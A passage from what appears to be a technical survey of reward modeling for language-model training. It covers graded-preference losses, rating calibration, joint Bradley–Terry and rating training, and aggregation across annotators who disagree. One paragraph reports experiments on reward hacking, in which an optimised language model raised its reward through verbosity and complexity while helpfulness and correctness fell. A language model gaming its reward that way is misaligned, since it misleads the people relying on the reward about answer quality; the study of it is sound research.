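Training can increase the scores and thresholds together. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if every training pair's gap already lies inside the band for its label, multiplying all the scores and thresholds by the same number above 1 always lowers the loss. The noise has a fixed size, so this scaling makes each label look more certain, and the loss approaches zero only as the scale goes to infinity. Contradictory labels on the same pair would prevent this, but when each pair has one label, a large network can learn to put nearly every gap in its band.

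The researchers therefore add a penalty, $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared thresholds. Without it, thresholds and scores kept growing in their runs. With $\lambda=1$ the thresholds settled within 100,000 steps, and with $\lambda=0.1$ they moved in sudden jumps before settling. $\lambda$ still needs tuning, and its best value varied between models and data sets, although the paper presents learned thresholds as a way to avoid hand-tuned margins and weights. $\lambda$ also affects the size of the scores, which matters when interpreting the results below.

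If swapping the two responses simply reverses the label, the thresholds are symmetric, with each negative threshold equal to minus its positive counterpart. Afsharrad and colleagues suggest that loss aversion or a negativity bias might break this symmetry. However, "A is much better than B" and "B is much worse than A" are the same label on this scale, so any asymmetry has to come from something tied to the responses' positions, such as their order on the screen. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, a difference of 0.13 in log-odds. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or that people may favour whatever they read last. In the first case, the scores should account for the difference, and symmetric thresholds are correct. In the second, asymmetric thresholds can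 absorb the bias, though randomising the order is simpler.

Afsharrad and colleagues also try an all-threshold loss, which turns each label into one yes-or-no question per threshold:

$$L=\sum_{l}-\log\sigma\big(\pm(\Delta-\zeta_l)\big),$$

where $\zeta_l$ are the thresholds, with a plus sign for those below the label's band and a minus sign for those above it. They describe this as a method without a probability model. But if the ordered logit is correct, each question has its minimum at the true gap, so both losses recover the same scores from unlimited data. The all-threshold loss counts six overlapping answers as if they were separate, which generally makes it less efficient. The formula printed in the paper also puts every positive grade one band too low, so that "slightly better" has the same loss as a tie. If the code does the same, the results below understate what this loss can do.

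### How well the ordered logit performed

The main experiments trained three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters separately on HelpSteer2 and its successor HelpSteer3, and tested them on RewardBench and another benchmark, RM-Bench, for a total of 12 settings.

| Loss | Average score | Settings with the best score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered logit, symmetric | 71.1% | 7 |
| Weight | 69.4% | 2 |
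| Margin | 69.1% | 1 |
| All-threshold | 68.0% | 1 |
| Ordered logit, asymmetric | 67.6% | 0 |
| Soft label | 66.8% | 1 |

The symmetric ordered logit has the best results, but its lead is small given that the experiments used a single random seed. The asymmetric version has only three more parameters and can represent everything the symmetric one can, yet it scores 3.5 points lower. Three parameters can hardly cause that much overfitting, so training difficulties or chance probably explain much of the difference. The comparison also leaves out plain Bradley–Terry, so it can't show whether using the grades is better than discarding them.

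A separate test on RewardBench does include plain Bradley–Terry, which ranked 433 pairs wrongly, compared with 282 for the symmetric ordered logit. This is the best evidence in the paper that the grades help, although it comes from one model and one data set. Training length may have favoured the ordered logit, because the main experiments made eight passes over the data, and Wang and colleagues found that Bradley–Terry overfitted their data after one.

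Afsharrad and colleagues put more emphasis on the size of the errors. When the ordered logit ranked a pair wrongly, it scored the rejected response 0.50 higher on average, compared with 3.83 for Bradley–Terry. They conclude that their model makes its mistakes with low confidence. But the paper doesn't adjust for the scale of the scores. The threshold penalty keeps the ordered logit's scores small, and Bradley–Terry has no similar limit. Multiplying all the Bradley–Terry scores by 0.13 would also reduce its average to 0.50 without changing any rankings. A fairer test would divide each model's error margins by its average score gap on correctly ranked pairs.

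The paper also reports that the model predicts the exact grade for 29.7% of 448 HelpSteer2 test pairs and about 55% of HelpSteer3 validation pairs. In HelpSteer2-Preference, 22% of pairs have a grade of 0 and another 33% are one step away. If the HelpSteer2 test pairs have the same mix, always predicting a tie would be exactly right 22% of the time and within one grade 55% of the time. The ordered logit was within one grade 72.5% of the time, so it has learned something about the strength of preferences, but its exact predictions are only modestly better than always predicting a tie.

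The same baseline casts doubt on another of the paper's claims, that thresholds must be learned together with the scores. The researchers fitted thresholds to already trained margin, weight and soft-label models, which then predicted the exact grade only 11% to 16% of the time, worse than always predicting a tie. But they fitted the thresholds on training pairs, where an overtrained model's score gaps are much larger than on new pairs. Fitting them on held-out pairs might have removed much of the difference.

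### Tests with corrupted grades

Afsharrad and colleagues then corrupted part of the HelpSteer2 training labels in two ways and measured the symmetric model's average score on RewardBench.

| Share of labels corrupted | Shifted by one grade | Replaced at random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 82.8% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 53.2% |

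The researchers call the shift systematic and say the learned thresholds absorb it. However, each shifted label moved up or down with equal probability, whereas an annotator who always grades too generously would shift labels in one direction. A one-grade shift also can't reverse a preference, since "slightly better" becomes either "better" or a tie. Because RewardBench only checks which response scores higher, plain Bradley–Terry might have held up just as well, but the paper doesn't test any other loss under noise. Corrupting every label gave a better score than corrupting three quarters of them, which suggests that chance alone can move these scores by several points.

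Random replacement is a harder test because, when a pair has a preferred response, three in seven replacement labels favor the other response. The model still learned a good deal when half of its labels were random.

### Grades as an estimate of what the crowd prefers

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, instead convert each grade to a number $Z$ between 0 and 1 and use it as the target in the soft-label loss. They assume only that, for every pair, the average of $Z$ over annotators equals the share of the population that prefers the first response. They call this assumption the wisdom of the crowd, after Francis Galton's report that 787 guesses at the weight of an ox averaged 1,197 pounds when the true weight was 1,198.

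The assumption is what justifies the soft label. Because the loss is linear in $Z$, only the average of $Z$ matters with unlimited data, so graded labels lead to exactly the same best-fitting reward as forced choices. The egg annotators are the simplest case, since a soft label can record the share of raters who prefer a response, as *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) describes.

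Finer grades help with limited data because they vary less around the average. Suppose 80% of people prefer A.

| Available values of $Z$ | Labels that average 0.8 | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 1 (80% of the time), 0 (20%) | 0.16 |
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 1 (60%), 0.5 (40%) | 0.06 |
| 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 0.75 (80%), 1 (20%) | 0.01 |

On these numbers, one five-level label is worth 16 forced choices. Liu, Pan and colleagues prove more generally that, under their assumption, Rademacher complexity is never higher with graded labels than with forced choices. Rademacher complexity measures how easily a class of models can fit random noise, and a lower value gives a better guarantee on new data.

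In the last row, no annotator prefers B, although 20% of the population does. The assumption therefore requires annotators to report what they think the population prefers, and to be nearly right. If they all reported their own taste instead, and each found the difference slight, 80% of labels would be 0.75 and 20% would be 0.25. The average would be 0.65, and the fitted gap would be 0.6 instead of 1.4.

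Liu, Pan and colleagues therefore recommend changing the instructions to define "slightly better" as meaning that 75% of people would prefer the response. They didn't test this on people, but used a large reward model to generate labels that satisfy the assumption by construction. With these labels, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored 76.7% on RewardBench after training on forced choices, 80.2% with three levels and 81.0% with five. The gain is substantial, but it shows what graded labels could achieve if annotators accurately estimated the share of people who would prefer each response.

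### When annotators use the grades differently

The ordered logit treats a grade as the size of a perceived difference, and the crowd account treats it as a level of agreement, but even a small difference can produce high agreement. If two answers are both correct and one is slightly tidier, 95% of people might prefer the tidier one. Under the HelpSteer2-Preference rubric, that answer is "slightly better". A soft label of 0.75 for this grade gives a gap of 1.1, whereas 95% agreement corresponds to 2.9. The lowest grade in *Llama 2*, "negligibly better/unsure", covers both a small difference and a lack of confidence.

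Averaging several annotators' grades mixes the meanings further. HelpSteer2-Preference had no tie option, and the pairs it leaves out as too close to call are ones where annotators disagreed. For example, grades of −1, −1 and 1 average to −0.33, which rounds to 0. Afsharrad and colleagues define a grade of 0 as "approximately equal" or unsure, so on this data their tie band partly measures disagreement.

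People also differ in how freely they use the top grades. Suppose the thresholds above describe most annotators, but those who label creative writing are more cautious and need a difference twice as large for each grade. If the model uses the common thresholds for everyone, it estimates a true gap of 1 between two stories as about 0.5. Reinforcement learning would then reward improvements in the language model's stories half as much. For the same gap, plain Bradley–Terry with ties dropped gives 1.3 for the cautious annotators and 1.1 for the others, because grading style affects the direction of a preference much less than its reported strength.

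A developer can measure part of the problem by having a second annotator judge some of the pairs at each grade. The share of pairs on which both annotators prefer the same response estimates the right soft label for that grade, which may be well below 0.95. In HelpSteer2-Preference, agreement on which response was better and by how much was only moderate, at 0.489 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.878 after Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar grades for each pair and removed pairs with wide disagreement or an average near zero, but it rose partly because they had removed people who disagreed.

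If the data records who gave each label, the model can fit separate thresholds for each person. *Bayesian Deck-of-cards-based Ordinal Regression with Sequential Preference Elicitation* (2026) does this for a single decision-maker, who shows the strength of a preference by placing blank cards between two options. An ordered logit learns how much strength each number of cards represents for that person. For a team of annotators, the model would need enough labels from each person to estimate their thresholds, and enough overlap in what they label to distinguish a cautious grader from someone who happened to see pairs closer in quality.

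## Training on absolute ratings

A graded comparison measures how far apart two responses are in quality, but two terrible responses can be as far apart as two excellent ones. A rating measures how good a single response is on a fixed scale, often from 1 to 5. The Bradley–Terry loss can't be applied directly to a rating, because it is computed from the difference between two responses' reward scores.

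### What each loss recovers

Suppose four annotators rate one response 5, 5, 5 and 1. The reward model receives the same prompt and response each time, so it has to make one prediction for all four ratings, and the loss determines which prediction is best. The table also gives the best prediction if the fourth annotator had chosen 4 instead of 1.

| Loss for a rating $y$ | What it recovers | 5, 5, 5, 4 | 5, 5, 5, 1 |
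|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error, $(y-r)^2$ | Mean | 4.75 | 4.00 |
| Absolute error, $\lvert y-r\rvert$ | Median | 5 | 5 |
| Huber loss with threshold 1 | A compromise between the two | 4.75 | 4.67 |
| Cross-entropy, $-\log q_y$ | Share of each level | 75% 5s, 25% 4s | 75% 5s, 25% 1s |
| Ordered logit | Latent score | 4.15 | 3.70 |

Squared error pulls the prediction towards each rating in proportion to its distance. If a response has three ratings of 5 and one of 1, the loss is lowest at the mean, 4, where each 5 pulls up by 1 and the 1 pulls down by 3. Absolute error pulls equally hard towards every rating, whatever its distance, so its loss is lowest at the median, 5. But the median can be unstable. With three 5s and three 1s, every prediction from 1 to 5 has the same absolute error. The Huber loss acts like squared error for nearby ratings and like absolute error for distant ones.

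Apart from constants, squared error is the negative log-likelihood of ratings with Gaussian noise of fixed variance. Five-point ratings can't be Gaussian, but this matters less than a wrong link function does for comparisons, because with enough data and a flexible network, minimizing squared error recovers the mean rating whatever the shape of the noise.

With a cross-entropy loss, the network outputs a probability for each rating level, and the best fit is the observed share of ratings at that level. This keeps the most information, but reinforcement learning needs a single number, so the developer still has to choose a summary, such as the mean or median.

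The ordered logit works as it did for graded comparisons, except that the response's latent score replaces the reward gap, and four thresholds, or cut-points, separate the five levels. The table uses cut-points of −3, −1, 1 and 3, but in practice the model would learn them along with the scores. A latent score of 3.70 predicts 67% 5s, 27% 4s and only 0.1% 1s, so the 1 counts as a very rare accident. The pull of such a rating on the score can't exceed 1.

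Resisting the outlier is right if the fourth annotator misread the prompt, but wrong if a quarter of users would hate the response. Developers often decide how to handle outliers before training. For HelpSteer2, a data set of ratings, Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar ratings of each response and averaged them, which would turn 5, 5, 5 and 1 into a 5. They filtered their preference labels in a similar way. A reward model's RewardBench score fell from 93.7% to 92.7% when they put back the pairs on which annotators strongly disagreed, and to 92.3% when they used every annotation instead of the closest three. These scores measure agreement with one set of benchmark labels, so they can't show whether the filter removed mistakes or minority tastes.

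### The distance between 3 and 4

Squared error treats rating levels as numbers with equal steps between them. The step from 3 to 4 counts as much as the step from 1 to 2, even if the lower step separates a dangerous answer from a harmless one.

Treating the rating levels as evenly spaced can change which response scores higher. Suppose every annotator rates response P a 3, while half rate response Q a 2 and the other half rate it a 5. A reward model trained with squared error would score Q higher, because its mean rating is 3.5. But if the five levels were really worth 0, 1, 3, 3.5 and 4, P would be worth 3 and Q only 2.5.

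An ordered model avoids the equal-step assumption by learning the cut-points, but it assumes that the noise is the same size everywhere on the latent scale. It also fits Q poorly, because a single latent score can't predict many 2s and 5s but no 3s or 4s.

### Correcting for how raters use the scale

Some annotators score more generously than others. Suppose response A deserves a 4 and response B a 3. If someone who scores everything one point too low rates A, and someone who scores everything one point too high rates B, A gets a 3 and B gets a 4. If one person had rated or compared both, their bias would have cancelled out.

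When responses are assigned to annotators at random, differences in how generously annotators rate mostly add noise. They cause bias if, for example, the generous annotators rate most of one language model's outputs, because the reward model can then learn to give higher scores to that model's style. An annotator who gives every response a 5 also provides no information about which responses are better.

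People also differ in how they use the middle of the scale. In a pilot for *IntelliAsk* (2026), a project on generating research questions, more than 85% of ratings on a five-point scale were 1s or 5s. When nearly all ratings are 1s or 5s, the mean mostly reflects the share of 5s.

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, fits a separate line for each rater. If $\hat r_{ji}$ is the reward model's score for the $i$-th response that rater $j$ saw, the predicted rating is

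$$s_{ji}=\alpha_j\,\hat r_{ji}+\beta_j,$$

where the offset $\beta_j$ measures generosity and the slope $\alpha_j$ measures how much the rater stretches the scale. A line fitted to a few ratings is unreliable, so the method moves each estimate towards the population average. For the offset,

$$\hat\beta_j^{\text{shrunk}}=\omega_j\hat\beta_j+(1-\omega_j)\beta_{\text{pop}},\qquad \omega_j=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+V_j},$$

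where $\tau^2$ is the variance of true offsets between raters and $V_j$ is the sampling variance of this rater's estimate. The slope has a similar formula. Statisticians call this empirical Bayes shrinkage, because the data also supply the estimate of $\tau^2$.

Suppose true offsets have a standard deviation of 15 points on a 100-point scale, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 24 points around each rater's line. If a rater seems 20 points too generous after six ratings, then $V=24^2/6=96$ and $\omega=225/321=0.70$, so the method uses an offset of 14. If the rater still seemed 20 points too generous after 60 ratings, it would use 19.

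Raj tested the method on PRISM, a data set in which people from 75 countries scored chatbot responses from 0 to 100. The reward model was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on PRISM's preference pairs. The table gives the root-mean-square error on held-out ratings from 1,394 people, each with at least six ratings.

| Calibration | Error, in points |
|---|---|
| None | 27.13 |
| One line for everyone | 25.52 |
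| A separate line for each rater | 23.73 |
| Separate lines with shrinkage | 23.33 |

Shrinkage reduces the error by 8.58% compared with a single line, and by 7.55% when the test uses only later ratings. Most of the gain comes from adjusting for generosity. Shrunken offsets alone reduce the error by 7.46%, and shrunken slopes alone by 0.74%. Demographics were a poor substitute for individual estimates. Of six characteristics, only gender predicted the offset, and it explained less than 2% of the variation. The remaining error of 23 points is still large, so scale use explains only a small part of why ratings are hard to predict.

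With about three ratings per person, the method did worse than a single line for everyone, and it started to help at five. It made predictions worse for 28% of raters. The method reduced error by 9.66% on a data set of harm ratings. On MultiPref, which has ordered categories, a formula predicted a gain of 18%, but the actual gain was 0.5%. When Raj grouped ratings by prompt instead of by person and used reward models trained to predict coherence, the method had more than twice the error of a single line for two of four base models. For ratings from 1 to 5, an ordered model with separate cut-points for each rater would be more natural.

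The correction also leaves ranking accuracy at 68.34%, because it is an increasing linear function and so can't change which of two responses scores higher. Raj reports that relabelling preference pairs with the corrected scores and training a new language model on them raised accuracy by 9 to 13 points. Since the correction doesn't change the rankings, this gain may come from relabelling with a reward model rather than from the correction. Someone training on ratings would want to remove each rater's offset from the labels before fitting the reward model, but the main experiments don't test this.

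### Ratings and comparisons of the same responses

Most studies can't separate the effect of the label format from the effect of the data, because rating data sets and comparison data sets contain different responses. Wang and colleagues designed HelpSteer2-Preference to solve this problem. Three to five annotators saw each prompt with two responses, rated each response on five attributes, including helpfulness and correctness, and then gave a graded preference between the two.

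The researchers trained the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model on each kind of label. The regression models were trained to predict ratings with a squared-error loss, and the loss for the best Bradley–Terry models weighted each pair by its grade.

| Training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Regression on all five attributes | 92.4% |
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0% |
| Weighted Bradley–Terry | 92.7% |
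| Helpfulness regression, then weighted Bradley–Terry | 93.7% |
| The same, with extrapolated weights | 94.1% |
| Helpfulness regression, then weighted Bradley–Terry on converted ratings | 92.9% |
| Weighted Bradley–Terry, then helpfulness regression | 92.2% |

The best regression score and the weighted Bradley–Terry score differ by less than the standard error. The five-attribute model scored slightly lower, even though the researchers had used RewardBench itself to choose the weights for combining its attributes. The formats also match more closely than they would in most projects, because annotators rated each response with the other in view and gave their preference straight afterwards. The difference in helpfulness ratings correlated at 0.90 with the preference grade.

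Training on ratings first and comparisons second gave the best results. The extrapolated version extended the weight change from the second stage by a factor of 1.52, a value found by search. The reverse order worked badly, probably because Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed range. The combined model's scores ranged from about −35 to 5, while the ratings ran from 0 to 4, so a regression that starts from such scores begins with very large errors.

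Ratings can be converted into comparisons by treating the response with the higher helpfulness rating as the winner. Using these pairs for the second stage of training gave a score of 92.9%, no better than the regression model alone. This is unsurprising, because the first stage had already used the same ratings, but it suggests that the rise to 93.7% came from new information in the preferences and not just from further training.

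Converting ratings into preferences means discarding pairs of responses with equal ratings, but annotators had an overall preference in 45.5% of these pairs. Two answers can both deserve a rating of "mostly helpful" even if one is slightly better. Subtracting two ratings also combines their errors, so a one-point difference may only reflect rounding or an annotator's hesitation.

Converted ratings also did worse than real preferences in DPO, where no earlier training stage had used the converted ratings. On AlpacaEval 2, a length-adjusted comparison judged by a GPT-4 model, the starting model scored 38.1. Training on real preferences raised the score to 40.4, and training on converted ratings lowered it to 32.6. This result is stronger evidence against conversion than the reward-model test, though it comes from one data set.

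The score of 94.1% put the combined model first among more than 140 on RewardBench on 1 October 2024. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B later reached 95.0%, according to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), but scored only 76.5% on the harder test in *RewardBench 2* (2025). In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), Wang, Zeng and colleagues called the original RewardBench no longer relevant, because the best models had nearly reached its ceiling and some of the correct choices could be identified from features such as answer formatting. Their new data set had more than 40,000 graded comparisons and no ratings, and they kept the weighted Bradley–Terry loss.

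On RM-Bench, their best Bradley–Terry model scored 82.4%, compared with 70.7% for the 2024 model. But when they used each as the reward for reinforcement learning, the language model trained with the 2024 model scored higher on Arena Hard, a set of difficult user prompts (80.7 versus 69.8). Training with another of their new reward models, which scored 79.9% on RM-Bench, gave an Arena Hard score of 87.0. A difference of a point or less between regression and Bradley–Terry on a benchmark is therefore a weak reason to choose one over the other.

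### Training both on one network

Instead of training in two stages, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, train on comparisons and ratings together. One network produces the hidden state $\phi$, and two linear layers, called heads, read it. The Bradley–Terry head turns it into a score, and the rating head predicts a vector of attribute ratings $\mathbf{s}$. The training loss adds the two errors:

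$$-\log\sigma\big(w^\top(\phi_{\text{chosen}}-\phi_{\text{rejected}})\big)+\lVert W^\top\phi-\mathbf{s}\rVert^2.$$

The comparisons and ratings can come from different prompts, because they only need to share the network underneath.

To connect the two losses, Zhang and colleagues show that a small squared error in the scores guarantees a small error in predicted preferences. Let $e_A$ and $e_B$ be the errors in the scores of two responses. The logistic curve is never steeper than ¼, so the predicted preference probability is wrong by at most $\tfrac14|e_A-e_B|$. If $\text{MSE}$ is the mean squared error of a score, averaging over pairs gives

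$$\mathbb{E}\,|\hat p-p|\;\le\;\tfrac14\sqrt{\mathbb{E}(e_A-e_B)^2}\;\le\;\tfrac14\sqrt{2\,\text{MSE}}.$$

The last step assumes that the errors of the two responses are not negatively correlated, which the paper does not state. Suppose two equally good responses get scores that are 0.5 too high and 0.5 too low. The MSE is 0.25, so the bound allows an error of at most 18 percentage points, but the model predicts a 73% preference for the first response instead of 50%, an error of 23 points. Without the assumption, the bound becomes $\tfrac12\sqrt{\text{MSE}}$, or 25 points here.

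The guarantee also doesn't hold in reverse, because adding the same constant to every score for a prompt can raise the squared error without changing the preference error. The bound concerns errors in the Bradley–Terry score, measured against a true reward in the same units. It therefore applies to accurate predictions of 1-to-5 ratings only if those ratings measure the same quality as the true reward, on the same scale.

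According to a separate theorem, joint training makes both heads more accurate because each kind of label adds information about the shared network. The proof assumes that both likelihoods are correct, that the estimates have no bias with unlimited data, and that better responses tend to get higher ratings overall. If one likelihood is wrong, training on its labels can instead make the shared network learn a worse reward. In the experiments, giving the rating loss ten times the weight of the Bradley–Terry loss made the Bradley–Terry head slightly worse than one trained alone.

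The results were better with equal weights. The next table gives accuracy for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on 400,000 comparisons from Unified-Feedback, with HelpSteer2 ratings added for the joint model. GRM is a competing method that also trains the network to retain its ability to generate text.

| Test data | Bradley–Terry alone | GRM | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unified-Feedback, same source as training | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.0% |
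| HHH-Alignment, different source | 73.4% | 79.6% | 83.2% |
| MT-Bench, different source | 71.2% | 73.4% | 73.4% |

The joint model had more labels than the other two, so the table doesn't separate the effect of the method from that of the extra data. A smaller experiment comes closer to separating them because it added no new judgments. It derived comparisons from the ratings in UltraFeedback and trained a joint model on both. That model's Bradley–Terry head scored 56.4% on RewardBench, compared with 52.9% for one trained on the comparisons alone, and its rating head scored 56.3%, compared with 50.0% for one trained on the ratings alone. Random guessing would score about 50%, so all of these models were weak.

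Zhang and colleagues also tested for reward hacking, in which a language model raises its reward without giving better answers. They trained reward models on one source of comparisons and optimised a 2-billion-parameter language model on prompts from another, with no KL penalty. A 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model trained on the second source stood in for human judgment. They also used each reward model to pick the best of up to 405 responses. The gold score rose under both methods with joint training, but with GRM it fell as the number of candidates grew.

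To explain the difference, the researchers tracked five attributes during optimisation. Under the plain Bradley–Terry reward, only complexity and verbosity increased, while helpfulness, correctness and coherence fell. Under the joint reward, all five increased. However, these scores came from the joint model's own rating head, so the comparison is less independent than it looks. When the researchers replaced the small reward model with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, plain Bradley–Terry showed no clear hacking on the new prompts, though joint training still had the higher gold score.

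### When to collect ratings

Ratings are most useful when a developer needs to know how good a response is, not only whether it beats another, as when filtering a training set. A regression model trained on helpfulness ratings predicts scores on the raters' scale, so a cutoff of 3 removes answers below "mostly helpful". Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero, so they don't allow such a cutoff. Ratings are also the practical choice when a chatbot user sees only one answer.

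For reinforcement learning, comparisons are usually a better first choice than absolute ratings. They remove the effect of some raters being more generous than others, and they distinguish between responses that would get the same rating. The two formats also treat disagreement between raters differently. A mean rating depends on how strongly people feel, while a Bradley–Terry score depends mainly on how many people prefer each response.

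Adding ratings is worthwhile when annotators are already reading both responses, because the extra questions take little time and the labels improved the reward model in both sets of experiments. The same person should rate both responses, and the developer should keep every raw rating with an annotator identifier. An average of 4 could come from four 4s or from 5, 5, 5 and 1, and none of the other losses can use that difference if the developer keeps only the average.

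## Fitting one reward to annotators who disagree

The difference between counting how many annotators prefer a response and measuring how strongly they prefer it matters most when annotators want different things. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input. The usual example is the annotator's identity, but labelling instructions can also be hidden context. In HH-RLHF, annotators judged some pairs on helpfulness and others on harmlessness, and when a model is trained on both sets, its input doesn't include which criterion applied.

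### Bradley–Terry people, but not a Bradley–Terry population

Suppose that every annotator follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, each with their own rewards. Half of them value response A above response B by 4, and the other half value the two equally. The mean gap is 2. The first group picks A 98.2% of the time and the second 50%, so A wins 74.1% of all comparisons. The fitted gap is the log-odds of that share:

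$$\log\frac{0.741}{0.259}=1.05.$$

This is about half the mean gap. The logistic curve flattens as the gap grows, so widening the gap beyond 4 adds almost no votes.

Suppose the first group values a third response, C, 4 below B, while the second group values it the same as A and B. B then beats C 74.1% of the time. The first group's gap between A and C is 8, but A beats C only 75.0% of the time. If the population followed a Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds for A over B and B over C would add up to 2.10, and A would beat C 89% of the time. No single set of scores fits all three pairs, even though each person's preferences perfectly fit their own set of scores. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that a single Bradley–Terry model can't in general represent a mixture of Bradley–Terry models.

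In this example the fit at least ranks A first, but Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a case where it also gets the order wrong. A company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from the students who use it. Response A explains the Pell Grant, a US government grant for low-income students, and response B covers something else instead. Most of the students come from high-income families and find A slightly less useful, but for the rest, that information may determine whether they can afford college.

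Suppose 80% of students prefer B by 1 and 20% prefer A by 10. On average, A is ahead by $0.2\times10-0.8\times1=1.2$. But B wins $0.8\times0.731+0.2\times0.00005=58.5\%$ of comparisons, so the fitted reward puts B ahead by 0.34, and reinforcement learning would teach the chatbot to leave the grant out. The table shows how the result changes with the strength of the minority's preference.

| Minority's preference for A | Mean gap, A minus B | Fitted gap, A minus B |
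|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.6 | −0.57 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.36 |
| 10 | 1.2 | −0.34 |
| 100 | 19.2 | −0.34 |

Once the low-income students are nearly certain to choose A, caring more can't change their labels.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, give a formula for this discount. They assume that each person's reward is a weighted sum of the response's features, and that the feature differences between paired responses are Gaussian. The Bradley–Terry fit is then proportional to a weighted average of the individual preference vectors, where a person's weight is the average variance, $p(1-p)$, of their choices. People who waver therefore get more weight than people who are sure. The formula implies that a person's contribution to the fit approaches a ceiling as their preferences get stronger, because their weight shrinks only in inverse proportion to that strength. This conflicts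 with the paper's claim that the fit ignores the most decisive people in the limit. If one person's reward gaps are typically about 1 and another's are ten times as large, the second contributes about 1.9 times as much to the fit.

### The learned order is the Borda count

When all pairs were equally common in the tax example, the fit ranked responses by their average win rate, the Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this holds for any hidden context, assuming unlimited data and a network that can give each response any score.

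The proof needs only the matching condition, under which each response's predicted wins equal its actual wins. For convenience, let each of the $n$ responses also meet itself and win half the time, which adds ½ to both sides. For every response $a$,

$$\sum_{c}\sigma(r_a-r_c)=\sum_c p_{ac}=n\,\mathrm{BC}(a).$$

The left side is $G(r_a)$, where $G(t)=\sum_c\sigma(t-r_c)$. $G$ is the same for every response and always increasing, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. The usual penalty on squared scores adds a positive multiple of $r_a$ to the left side, which still increases with $r_a$, so the order stays the same.

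If each person always picks the response they value more, the Borda count of $a$ is the share of responses that a person ranks below $a$, averaged over people. The fit in effect replaces each person's utilities with ranks. How strongly a person prefers one response to another affects the fit only if they rank other responses between the two, so it has no effect when there are only two responses.

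People other than intense minorities can also lose out. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct an example with the same percentages as the tax example. Sixty percent of people value response A at 10, and the rest value it at 0. Ninety percent value response B at 3, and the other 10%, all of whom value A at 0, value B at 1. Everyone values response C at 2.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average utility | 6.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
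| Borda count | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

Every majority agrees with the order by average utility, but Bradley–Terry still puts B first, as it did in the tax example.

### When the order by average utility survives

Disagreement doesn't always change the order of responses. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda order matches the order by average utility, except for some unusual distributions, if people's deviations from each response's average utility are independent across responses and have the same distribution for each. This requires opinions to be equally divided about every response, which is plausible for two competent answers to a factual question. It is not plausible for the Pell Grant example, where one response matters enormously to some people and the other is of mild interest to everyone.

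Aouad and colleagues use a weaker condition, that individual reward gaps are spread symmetrically around their mean. If this holds, the majority in each pair prefers the response with the higher average utility. The gaps of 4 and 0 in the first example are symmetric around 2. In the grant example, the gaps of −1 for most students and 10 for a few are far from symmetric.

Symmetry doesn't make the Bradley–Terry fit reliable, because that fit doesn't follow majorities when there are more than two responses. Aouad and colleagues therefore replace its loss with the number of labels the scores contradict. With 100 labels on each pair in the tax example, the order A, B, C agrees with 210 of the 300 labels and the order B, A, C with 190, so the new loss puts A first. They tested the method on simulated people modelled on real ones, without imposing symmetry. The learned scores disagreed with the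 population's average preference on 8% of pairs, compared with 12% for the Bradley–Terry loss.

The counting loss recovers only an order or, when rewards are linear in the features, the direction of the average preference vector. Its error bound also shrinks slowly, with the cube root of the number of labels, so halving the bound takes eight times as many labels. A model trained with this loss would still leave out the Pell Grant, because most students prefer the response that doesn't mention it.

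### Why comparisons cannot identify the average

A better loss wouldn't fix the grant example, because the labels are ambiguous. B would also win 58.5% of comparisons if every student preferred it by 0.34. Average utility favours A in the real population and B in this imaginary one, but anonymous labels on this pair look identical in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this kind of impossibility for annotators who never make mistakes, and Shirali and colleagues extend it to any smooth link function, including the logistic.

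Squared-error regression on utilities avoids this problem because it recovers the mean. If annotators could report how much each response is worth to them, A's mean utility would be 1.2 higher than B's. Ratings on a five-point scale are a poor substitute because they can differ by at most 4 points. If the low-income students rated A four points above B and the others rated it one point below, the mean ratings would be equal.

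Asking annotators how much they would pay for a better response sets no fixed upper limit on their answers. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves that data on willingness to pay can identify the best language model in cases where comparisons can't. The proof uses two models, each better on one of two prompts. Comparisons show which model is better on each prompt but not which difference matters more, even with a single annotator. But willingness to pay also depends on income. The students who need the Pell Grant most could offer the least for advice about it, so average willingness to pay might favour them even less than a vote would.

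### How much average utility this can cost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate the worst possible loss. They put each person's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and assume a person prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability $\sigma\big(\beta(u(x)-u(y))\big)$. They call $\beta$ the temperature, although a higher $\beta$ means less noise. $\beta$ is the reward gap between a response worth 1 and one worth 0. If people pick the worse of those two 1% of the time, $\beta$ is 4.6.

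The distortion of a training method is the largest ratio, over all possible populations, of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves with unlimited comparisons. The best achievable average is the highest anyone could reach knowing everybody's utilities. A distortion of 1 is perfect. The bounds in the table are approximate and hold for large $\beta$.

| Method | Free to choose any response | Must stay near a reference model |
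|---|---|---|
| Any method, with one comparison per person | at least $\beta/2$ | at least $\beta/2$ |
| Reward model, then reinforcement learning | between $\beta$ and $\beta^2/4$ | at least exponential in $\beta$ |
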